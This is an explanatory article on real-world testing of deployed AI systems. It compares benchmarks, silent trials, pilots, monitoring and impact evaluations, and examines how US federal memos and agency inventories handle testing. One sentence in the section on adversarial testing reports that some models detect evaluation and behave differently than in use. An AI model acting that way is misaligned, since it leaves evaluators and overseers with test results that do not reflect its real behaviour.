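# Real-world testing of deployed AI systems as a required safety control: methods, documentation and limits

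## What real-world testing is and how it differs from a benchmark

Real-world testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means trying a system with the inputs, users and surroundings of its intended use, before or after full release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a system away from its place of use. Benchmarks are the most widely used tool for evaluating AI, but governments have begun to ask for real-world evidence. US federal agencies must test AI before they rely on it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and European Union law defines testing in real-world conditions.

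Results from benchmarks and real-world testing can differ. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most testing before release takes place in controlled environments, and that models have behaved unexpectedly in use even after extensive testing of this kind.

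### Models, systems and benchmarks

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it that makes the output usable. In an office that uses AI to read paper forms, the model converts the image of a form into text. The system also includes the scanner, the software that finds the fields on the page, the rule that sends doubtful readings to a clerk, and the database that receives the result. The system can fail even when the model reads well, for instance because the scanner crops the bottom line of every page.

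How much this matters depends on how closely people and software work together. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, sorts AI into three kinds. An element, such as a route planner, does one narrow job within a larger system, and engineers can test it largely in isolation. An independent system combines several components and interacts with people through a fixed interface. A joint cognitive system, such as a pilot and an aircraft, can reach its goal only if the human and machine respond to each other, so a test without the human leaves out part of the system.

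Benchmarks mostly measure models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

A benchmark score is an average over the cases in the benchmark, and the mix of cases may be different where the system is used. Suppose the document reader gets 95% of typed forms right and 70% of handwritten ones. If 90% of the benchmark's forms are typed, the score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. In an office where only 40% of forms are typed, the same model gets 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of forms, but the office will have 200 faulty readings in every thousand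 forms rather than the 75 expected from the benchmark score. A bigger benchmark with the same mix would not help, because with 1,000 test forms the sampling error is already only about 1.6 percentage points either way, far smaller than the 12.5-point gap.

A benchmark can also rank products differently from real-world use. A rival product that reads 90% of typed forms and 85% of handwritten ones scores below the first product on the benchmark, with 89.5%, but above it in the office, with 87%.

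An office that knows its own proportions of typed and handwritten forms can reweight the benchmark's scores if the publisher reports a score for each type. But reweighting corrects only for recorded differences. If the office's applicants have worse handwriting than the people who filled in the benchmark's forms, or send phone photos, the 70% figure no longer holds.

A score can also mislead when a benchmark measures something other than what its publisher says it measures. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence that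 the benchmark measured the intended phenomenon, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one of the review's examples, a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark cannot predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, only a very large coding error could have turned a reassuring figure into "fewer than 10%".

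Data from the field need the same scrutiny. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, argues that operational records support a claim about a system's capability only when evaluators state the assumptions that connect the two. For example, the number of times the office's clerks correct the document reader depends on how carefully they check as well as how often the reader errs. Corrections could fall because the reader has improved or because tired clerks are missing more errors.

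Benchmarks cost little, and anyone can quickly repeat them on the next version of a model. Every model faces the same questions, so a buyer can compare more products than a single office could afford to try. In one statistical study, NIST researchers ran 22 language models through three popular benchmarks. A benchmark can also include rare and dangerous cases that might take years to appear in ordinary work, and when a model fails one, no member of the public is harmed by a lost payment or a missed diagnosis. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

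The fixed questions that make a benchmark repeatable also leak into the data developers use to build their next models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues report that models did markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which probably reflects such leakage.

### What can be real in a test

Four things in a test can be real or artificial, and they vary independently.

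- **Inputs.** The office can try the document reader on a prepared collection of forms or on this morning's post.
- **Users.** The people who work with the output can be the clerks who will do so every day, volunteers playing the part of clerks, or nobody at all.
- **Surrounding software and procedures.** The reader can run on a researcher's computer, or behind the office's own scanner with the office's own rules about what a clerk must check.
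- **Consequences.** Somebody may act on the output, so that an error delays an actual applicant's money, or the output may go into a file for later study.

Making one of these real does not make the others real. Running genuine forms on a researcher's computer does not test the scanner. Clerks who know that a session is an exercise may check more carefully than they would on a busy Friday, or less carefully because their mistakes harm nobody. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that model-centred metrics obscure these differences between users, workflows and settings.

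The main methods of testing fall into a rough order by how much they make real.

| Method | Inputs | Users | Surrounding software and procedures | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed set | None | Test software only | None |
| Simulation and adversarial testing | Invented or hostile | None, or testers | Sometimes the full system | None intended |
| Silent running | Live | None | Live up to the output, not beyond it | None |
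| Pilot | Live, limited number | Real, limited number | Real | Real, limited in scale |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Live | Real | Real | Real |
| Impact evaluation | Live | Real | Real | Real, with a comparison |

Strictly, only the last three are real-world testing, since silent running has no users. People often count silent running too, because the inputs and much of the machinery are real. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) order methods in a similar way, from benchmarks through usability studies, adversarial testing and field tests to long-term studies of a system. Their order follows the effects each method can reveal, from the model's immediate outputs to slow changes in how an organisation works. They also admit that the more realistic methods are slower and more expensive, and require staff from several disciplines and consent procedures for participants.

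### The methods and their limits

**Simulation and adversarial testing.** In a simulation, software imitates the users or the environment. This lets developers of self-driving cars, for instance, rehearse situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. However, people can only simulate situations they have imagined or already encountered. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but gives little idea how often ordinary users will run into it, because they aren't trying to cause it. Rao and colleagues point out a problem that affects every artificial test, which is that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently than they do in use.

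In **silent running**, the system processes live inputs and evaluators record its outputs, but decision-makers do not see them. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, built software to manage such trials in pathology, and three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a genetic mutation from tissue images. They list faults that a test on stored data can miss: the live data feed differs from the research copy, the system fails to pick out eligible patients in time, or the result arrives too late for a doctor to use. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, describes a subtler one. Researchers sometimes clean a historical dataset using facts that nobody could have known at the time of prediction. For example, they may drop patients who later turned out to have another disease,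 which a live system cannot do.

Silent running also tests the system on the true mix of cases. The office with the handwritten forms would discover its 80% within days if somebody compared the readings with the ground truth (the correct answers). Evaluators often neglect this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical scores, and far fewer described checking outputs against a clinical ground truth on site. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an account of the review by Adelaide University, which led it.

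Even a well-run silent trial does not test how people respond to a system's outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that first ran in Britain's National Health Service with its outputs hidden from radiologists. Hiding the outputs removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny, but also made it impossible to measure that bias.

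A **pilot** is live use of limited scale and duration, meant to inform a decision about full release. Staff see the outputs and act on them, so over-reliance, workarounds and unexpected extra work start to appear. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that many of AI's effects come from how people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too much. Tests of model capability largely overlook these effects.

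Pilots are poor at detecting rare harms. If an AI system misreads one form in 10,000 and wrongly stops someone's benefits, a pilot of 1,000 forms has about a 90% chance of including no such case. Sites that volunteer may also have keener or better-trained staff than sites that adopt the system later, and a few weeks may be too short for staff to develop bad habits.

**Post-deployment monitoring** tracks a system after release, when it is used enough for rare failures to occur and evaluators can follow changes over time. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

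The workshops also produced a long list of obstacles. Ground truth is often late, costly or missing altogether. For example, once the office stops typing in forms by hand, it no longer has a correct version to compare with the automated form reader's output. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the system's performance, is hard to detect for the same reason. Monitoring also finds harm after it has begun to affect people, which is a serious objection to using it in place of testing beforehand.

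Monitoring can show that forms now take seven days to process instead of ten, but not whether the AI caused the change. To find out, evaluators carry out an impact evaluation, which estimates what would have happened without the system. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) separates this question from technical benchmarking and describes several ways to answer it. The strongest is random assignment, in which chance decides which staff get the system, or which get it early and which late. An organisation can often control access to AI software person by person, which is much harder with a new road or hospital.

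Where random assignment is impossible, evaluators can compare trends. Say processing time falls from ten days to seven in an office with the document reader, and from ten days to eight in a similar office without it. The estimated effect is one day, not three, assuming the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Evaluators need processing times from before the system arrived, so they have to plan the comparison early.

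An accurate system may have no effect because staff ignore it or because something else caused the delay, while a mediocre one may save a lot of time if clerks catch its mistakes quickly. The result applies only to the version and setting tested, and the developer may have replaced that version before the study ends. Such studies are also rare. According to the UK guidance, evaluators had carried out few of them on AI as of 2024. Drug trials are routine in medicine, but HealthDay (2026) reported an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in which only three of 1,357 US-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

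The methods from benchmark to impact evaluation are ordered by realism, but organisations need not use them in that order. An impact evaluation can take place during a pilot, and engineers commonly go back to a benchmark after a field test reveals a fault.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces distinguished laboratory performance from performance in use long before modern AI. The US Air Force, which set up a central test organisation in 1951, has traditionally divided testing into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check that an aircraft or weapon meets its technical specifications and contract terms. In operational testing, representative personnel use it in the planned environment, under conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether it can accomplish the mission. Civilian engineering makes a similar distinction.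 NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the user.

The Air Force tested designs in two phases that did not overlap, first developmental and then operational. A design that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers. One that passed moved on to operational testing, and if it failed there, it returned to the developmental phase. A design that passed both could enter service.

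The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence, which had worked well for most weapon systems over 70 years, fails for AI and other software. An airframe changes little after it passes, but an AI model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain. Its developers then retrain it, which leaves the Air Force with a model that has passed neither phase. The committee proposed that testing continue once a system is in operation, and that each retrained model be tested under both the old and the newly observed conditions.

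## The US federal rule on testing AI before agencies use it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management, sets the rules for their use of AI. Under President Biden, OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), numbered M-24-10, required agencies to test AI in conditions close to those of actual use before relying on it for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. OMB replaced it under President Trump with a shorter memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), numbered M-25-21, which kept the duty to test but dropped the requirement for realistic conditions.

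Neither memo covers AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules in both.

### The 2024 requirement

Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to test whether the AI, and any components that relied on it, would work "in its intended real-world context". Tests should match the conditions of use as closely as possible, and testers should consider feedback from the staff who operate the system and the customers it affects. An office with an automated form reader would therefore have to test it on the office's own mail and scanner, with its clerks correcting doubtful readings. It would also have to check that the database receiving the results could handle the errors.

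The rule said that an agency should not use an AI system if the test results did not show that it would deliver its expected benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced. Agencies "must" test, but the rule used the weaker "should" for testing in realistic conditions and for abandoning a system that failed. A firmer clause later in the rule required agencies to stop using a system already in use as soon as practicable if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough.

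Much of this language came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House white paper. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the two testing clauses and find whole phrases in common. Sorelle Friedler helped write the white paper and contributed to the 2024 memo, so the article is partly an insider's account. The white paper was stricter in calling for developers to compare a system with the existing procedure and to treat the performance of the people now doing the work as a minimum for the AI. The 2024 memo's testing clause has no such baseline.

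Before issuing the memo, OMB published a draft and received 208 written comments. To reduce repetition, many commenters proposed that OMB fold the AI requirements into central approval schemes such as FedRAMP, which assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies don't each have to start from scratch. OMB's reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), rejects the idea, using the example of a text-summarisation system that an agency might apply to news articles or to applications for veterans' benefits. The real-world test would differ greatly between the two uses. A summary that omits one sentence of a news article does little damage, but the same fault in a benefits application could remove the medical evidence on which the claim depends.

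The reply is convincing about the test itself but less so about the surrounding paperwork, much of which would be the same at every agency. OMB partly conceded this by arranging for agencies to share templates and technical information on testing. It also moved the compliance deadline from August to December 2024, after many commenters said the original date was too early.

### What changed in 2025

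The 2025 memo requires agencies to develop pre-deployment testing and prepare plans for reducing risks "that reflect expected real-world outcomes". "Real-world" now describes the outcomes the agency expects, and the memo does not specify the conditions of the test. The office could run its form reader on a stored sample of last year's forms, estimate how many applicants would be harmed by a misreading, and write a plan for catching the errors. That would plausibly satisfy the new clause even if no clerk had used the system. The phrase could even be read as describing only the plans and not the testing.

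The two memos differ in several other duties that bear on testing.

| Duty | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Covers the impact assessment and the test results | Covers the impact assessment |
| Accepting the risk | Review feeds into an existing approval process | A named official signs |
| Retesting | At least yearly and after significant changes, in a real-world context | On a schedule the agency sets, with reassessment after significant changes |
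| Monitoring | Required throughout use | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Differences between groups | Real-world check of performance across demographic groups | No separate check |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, where the law allows | None |
| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | None, except in some pilots |
| Appeal to a human | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |

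The main requirement that remains is the impact assessment, a document in which the agency sets out what the AI is for and what could go wrong. It is now more demanding in one respect. Agencies must compare the AI's benefits with their existing processes, which brings back something like the white paper's baseline, and must also set out its costs and any expected savings. An official must also now sign the assessment to accept the risk. Before that, a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development must comment on the assessment, and the official must receive those comments. But the reviewer no longer has to see the test results, so could approve a careful assessment without learning how the system performed.

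The loss of yearly retesting matters most for systems that change often. Under the 2025 memo, a modification is "significant" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency needs to test the updated system to know whether this has happened, but the memo requires such testing only where feasible. A fixed yearly test avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change first.

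The check for differences between groups drew objections in comments on the 2023 draft. Some commenters warned that agencies would struggle to obtain the demographic data. Others did not want agencies to collect it at all, fearing that they would use it for other purposes. OMB responded by focusing on data that agencies could already access easily. The 2025 memo keeps only a general instruction to look for adverse impacts, including any that may violate laws on privacy, civil rights or civil liberties. Friedler and Selbst argue that this limits the concern to discrimination that is already illegal, and they point out that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the text. If the form reader made more mistakes with older applicants because more of them write by hand, the 2024 memo would have required the office to measure that gap and to reduce it if it led to harmful bias. Under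 the 2025 memo, the office could leave the gap unmeasured unless somebody suspected a breach of the law.

Removing the notices also takes away a source of evidence. People who know that AI contributed to a refusal can report that it misread their form, so the agency learns of errors its staff missed.

It is unclear how far OMB meant to weaken testing. The new memo has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in the old one, and Friedler and Selbst think that whoever drafted it was trying to shorten it as well as change policy. They find the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences, and they count pre-deployment testing among the practices that survived. They also suggest that OMB made some of the cuts because it no longer had to explain to agencies what an assessment involved, as it did in the first memo. That explanation is less persuasive for the testing clause. The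 2025 memo's advice on buying AI encourages "testing in real-world conditions" "where practicable", so the drafters evidently knew about such testing and made it optional.

### Testing a system the agency cannot inspect

Agencies buy much of their AI, and a vendor may refuse to reveal its source code, model or training data. Both memos, in almost identical wording, require an agency without this access to test the AI anyway, using other methods. OMB gives two examples.

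The agency can query the service and observe the outputs. The office would send the form reader 1,000 forms that clerks had already entered correctly, compare its readings with the clerks' entries, and calculate separate error rates for typed forms, handwritten forms and phone photos. This shows how often the system fails on those forms, but not why, and the result may no longer hold once the vendor updates the model.

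Alternatively, the agency can give its test data to the vendor, which runs the test and reports the results. This is simpler for an agency with few technical staff, but the vendor benefits from a good score and now has the test questions. Both memos warn agencies to make sure vendors do not train their systems on test data.

Neither method has to involve the people who will work with the system. But an agency can run a field test without seeing any code, because its clerks work only with the outputs. Lack of access makes failures harder to explain or predict, but it doesn't justify testing only in the laboratory.

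In 2023, some commenters objected to any documentation of training data. They argued that exhaustive records were infeasible for very large datasets and could expose trade secrets, and that agencies should judge systems by their outputs instead. OMB agreed to accept descriptive summaries but kept some questions about vendors' data, reasoning that flawed training data harms performance later. Testing outputs is the better guide to how a system will perform on familiar cases, but knowing about the training data helps with unfamiliar ones, for instance by alerting the office that its form-reading software was not trained on forms in Spanish.

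### Testing terms in the purchasing rules

OMB's companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), contains the strongest surviving language on realistic tests. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. Where practicable, agencies should seek demonstrations in scenarios that closely reflect the real operating environment, including the agency's own networks. When they evaluate proposals, they must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable".

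Contracts must then let the agency keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter or twice a year. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The procurement memo allows vendors to run tests where that is most appropriate, if the agency monitors them closely and, where practicable, gets results detailed enough to reproduce. The advice to keep data from the vendor is in tension with the main memo's suggestion that agencies give vendors evaluation data, but an agency could satisfy both memos by giving the vendor one set of test data and withholding a second.

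These terms apply to purchases whether or not the AI affects anybody's rights, so they are broader than the main memo. They do not cover systems that agencies build themselves, or common products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. They also focus on inputs rather than on how staff respond to the outputs.

Later purchasing rules rely more on vendors' own evidence. The December 2025 memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out an order by President Trump that language models bought by the government be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request a vendor's acceptable use policy, user guides and summary documents on the model, which often include benchmark scores. If they need more, they can request bias evaluations and further benchmark results. Where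 practicable, they should avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs.

None of this is a field test, but agencies also had to give staff a way to report outputs that break the two principles, which is a modest form of post-deployment monitoring. The December memo adds to the earlier ones without replacing them, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

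The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been drafting a standard AI clause. The first draft, in March 2026, would have imposed requirements on performance standards and on how vendors manage changes to their systems, according to *AI for Government* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. GSA published a revised proposal in June, which covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical development where contractors use language models on government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties.

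### Deciding that a use is not high-impact

The 2025 memo requires agencies to test AI before use only if it is high-impact, meaning that its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or safety. The 2024 memo used the same "principal basis" criterion but had separate categories for rights and safety.

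OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, decisions on benefits and the hiring of federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption. In 2024 only its chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. Since 2025 another appropriate official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the officer can overrule the decision at any time. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to describe each high-impact use of off-the-shelf AI individually in the public record, though not every use.

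In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI in federal hiring falls outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the advice extends to tools that help evaluate individual applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

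Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. His main example was summaries of candidates and recommendations about them.

The 2025 memo supports OPM's reading, since it allows that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision. The memo also states that human oversight does not by itself settle the matter, which OPM acknowledges. But OPM's argument depends on how officials behave. A manager with 400 applications and an AI ranking may read the top 20 closely and never look at the rest, so that the AI has in effect rejected 380 people. To find out whether reviews are independent, an agency would have to observe managers using the tool, and it is no longer required to do this once it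 has classified the tool as low-impact.

### The pilot exemption

The 2025 memo exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices, including testing beforehand and the impact assessment, on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
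- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

A pilot is the most realistic test an agency can run before full release, but it can hurt people because its consequences are real. An applicant who wrongly loses a payment during a pilot is no better off than one who loses it after full release, but has a weaker claim to the safeguards.

OMB's conditions set no maximum scale or duration. At an agency that handles five million claims a year, a pilot covering 2% of them would still affect 100,000 people. The right to opt out belongs to those who "may interact with the AI", which might not include someone whose form a system reads in a back office. The certifying officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. None of the conditions requires the agency to measure anything, so a pilot could run for months and end in a decision to expand without producing an error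 rate.

There is a reasonable case for some exemption. If an agency had to complete a fully realistic test before any live use, it could never start, because a fully realistic test is itself live use. Paperwork can also take more effort than a small trial justifies. Ten clerks might find within two weeks that a tool is useless, but an agency that had to finish an impact assessment first might never let them try it. Delay can also harm applicants if they keep waiting months for a slow manual process that AI could have improved.

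These arguments support a narrower exemption than the one OMB wrote. They justify starting a pilot before the real-world testing is complete, but they don't justify omitting human appeals, which might take one experienced clerk a few hours a week in a small pilot. They also don't justify skipping silent running or failing to try the system on stored records first.

The 2024 memo came closer to this by encouraging pilots as the final stage of testing before a wider release, "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards in place". It exempted AI that an agency used solely to compare products or to carry out the required tests under controlled conditions, but a footnote barred agencies from applying that exemption to real-world use unless the memo specifically allowed it. European Union law also sets specific controls for trials on the public, and for certain systems requires a written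 plan before anyone tests them on people outside a laboratory.

The effect of the exemption depends largely on how agencies interpret the fourth condition. If an agency applies every safeguard that is practicable in a small trial, the exemption gives it little more than permission to begin. But if it finds most of the safeguards impracticable, it can use an untested system on real cases with little beyond its chief AI officer's certificate.

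### Waivers and the duty to stop

The chief AI officer can still waive testing for a high-impact system that is past the pilot stage. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply to a flood-warning system if switching it off for months of testing would leave people in more danger than running it untested. The second is looser because the agency judges which operations are critical and which impediments are unacceptable.

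Commenters on the 2023 draft thought waivers gave one official too much discretion. They suggested publishing waiver requests, reviewing waivers periodically, limiting their length or abolishing them. OMB kept waivers but required the officer to certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and the agency to publish a summary of each one with its justification, so far as law and policy allow. Vought retained both requirements. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. On paper, this procedure is stricter than the one for pilot programs, whose certificates the agency must track but need not publish.

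An agency without a waiver must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The first deadline was 1 December 2024, which OMB could extend by up to a year. The 2025 memo set a new deadline, giving agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies switch systems off. In response, OMB cited two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, along with its older authority over how agencies manage information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB declined to commit to that penalty in advance, noting that the statutes do not specify it. The memos create no rights for the public, so enforcement falls mainly to OMB and the agencies.

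Friedler and Selbst think some reliance on agencies is unavoidable because OMB has one technical office for thousands of uses of AI and lacks the medical or legal expertise to judge many of them. OMB can check whether an agency ran a test much more easily than whether the test was any good. Friedler and Selbst expect compliance to vary between agencies, and they think how well the rules work will depend on how willing each administration is to enforce them and on public attention.

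Canada instead has its departments complete a questionnaire that produces a risk score. A higher score brings stricter duties, such as peer review and approval from a more senior official. Departments must publish the completed assessments. The 2025 memo requires US agencies to publish a list of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, but not their impact assessments or test results.

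## What US agencies report about their testing

The main public evidence of testing by US agencies is the AI use case inventory, a yearly list in which each agency describes its uses of AI and the safeguards it applies. President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress later required them by law. Each agency posts its own list, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines them into one file that excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

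The 2025 file lists 3,611 AI uses from 41 agencies, and the agencies classify 445 of these uses as high-impact. OMB asks one multiple-choice question about testing. The public can learn from the answer whether an agency reports having tested a system, but not how well the system performed.

### The testing question in 2024 and 2025

The form in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) included a question about whether the agency had tested an AI use "in operational or real-world environments" to understand its performance and its impact on people. A benchmark alone would not fit that wording, so an office whose form-reading software had scored 92.5% on a publisher's collection of forms could not truthfully have answered yes until it had tried the software on the mail it received.

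For 2025, OMB asked only, "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" The question doesn't specify where the testing took place, so an agency could answer yes on the basis of a benchmark alone, even one that the vendor ran. Agencies can also answer that testing is in progress. The new wording follows the 2025 memo, which dropped the call for realistic test conditions.

OMB changed several other questions that help a reader judge a test.

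| Subject | 2024 form | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguard answers | All rights- or safety-impacting uses | Fully deployed high-impact uses |
| Testing | In operational or real-world environments | Before deployment |
| Data used for evaluation | Description of agency-owned data, and whether documentation exists | Description of any data |
| Source code | Whether the agency has access | Whether the project includes custom code, with a link if it is open source |
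| Supplier | Contract number | Vendor's name |

Under the first change, agencies no longer have to report publicly whether anyone tested an AI system before its pilot, even though staff in a pilot already act on the system's outputs.

The 2025 form is better in some ways. It includes the vendor's name, which means more to most readers than a contract number, and agencies must now describe evaluation data they do not own. But the same box covers data used "to train, fine-tune, and/or evaluate" the model, so an agency can fill it with a sentence only about training. Neither form has a box for the number of test cases, the error rate or the name of the tester.

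### How much testing agencies report

Federal chief information officer Martorana (2025) reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights- or safety-impacting AI uses in 2024, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed uses in this category already complied with the minimum practices.

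Martorana gave no figure for real-world testing, and her percentages did not cover the Justice Department. In December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, 227 of them rights- or safety-impacting. By late January four more agencies had reported, and the updated inventory (2025) listed 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting. All 124 of the added rights- or safety-impacting uses came from the Justice Department, so Martorana's percentages left out about a third of the uses they seemed to describe.

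Most of the safeguard answers for 2025 are blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside compilation of OMB's file, counts 45 high-impact uses with testing established, 82 with testing in progress and 318 (71% of the 445) with no answer. The 71% is not a non-compliance rate, because the 445 uses include pilots, retired systems and systems still in development, none of which had to answer.

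The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for much of the difference. It reported 215 high-impact uses, but only about 94 were in full use early in 2026, based on the 90 it listed in April after moving or retiring four. The VA did not have to give an answer for the other 121. Excluding them leaves at most 324 deployed high-impact uses across the government.

The lower limit assumes that the VA's entries in OMB's file were all blank and that agencies answered the question only for deployed systems. The first assumption is probably right, because the VA added its safeguard sections only in April. The 127 answers would then represent 127 deployed systems at other agencies, and adding the VA's 94 gives at least 221.

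| Answer on testing | Share of all 445 high-impact uses | Estimated share of deployed high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10% | 14–20% |
| In progress | 18% | 25–37% |
| Blank | 71% | 43–61% |

Even at the favourable end of these rough estimates, agencies reported finished testing for only one deployed high-impact system in five.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some required information about safeguards. Blank entries alone are unlikely to explain such a high figure, so Brookings probably counted unfinished safeguards as missing too.

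An agency may have run a test even if it left the entry blank. The VA described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in its first 2025 list, and Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo, accepts that the department may be taking the same care and publishing less. But she told FedScoop that the omission gave her "a lot less confidence" in the people running the systems (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

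### Two entries from immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An officer scans a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, whose systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details. CBP's supplier is the technology company NEC.

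ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app as high-impact and in operation since 20 May 2025. In the version DHS posted in January 2026, ICE described its pre-deployment testing as "In-progress". ICE had by then been using the app for eight months, so any testing still under way was no longer pre-deployment testing. ICE still had until April to meet OMB's deadline.

ICE gave similar answers for the impact assessment, the independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and appeals. Under potential impacts, it wrote that the impact assessment would identify them.

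Members of Congress had asked ICE whether and how it tested the app before using it, according to MeriTalk. In its entry, ICE says that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models because CBP owns them, and refers readers to CBP's entry.

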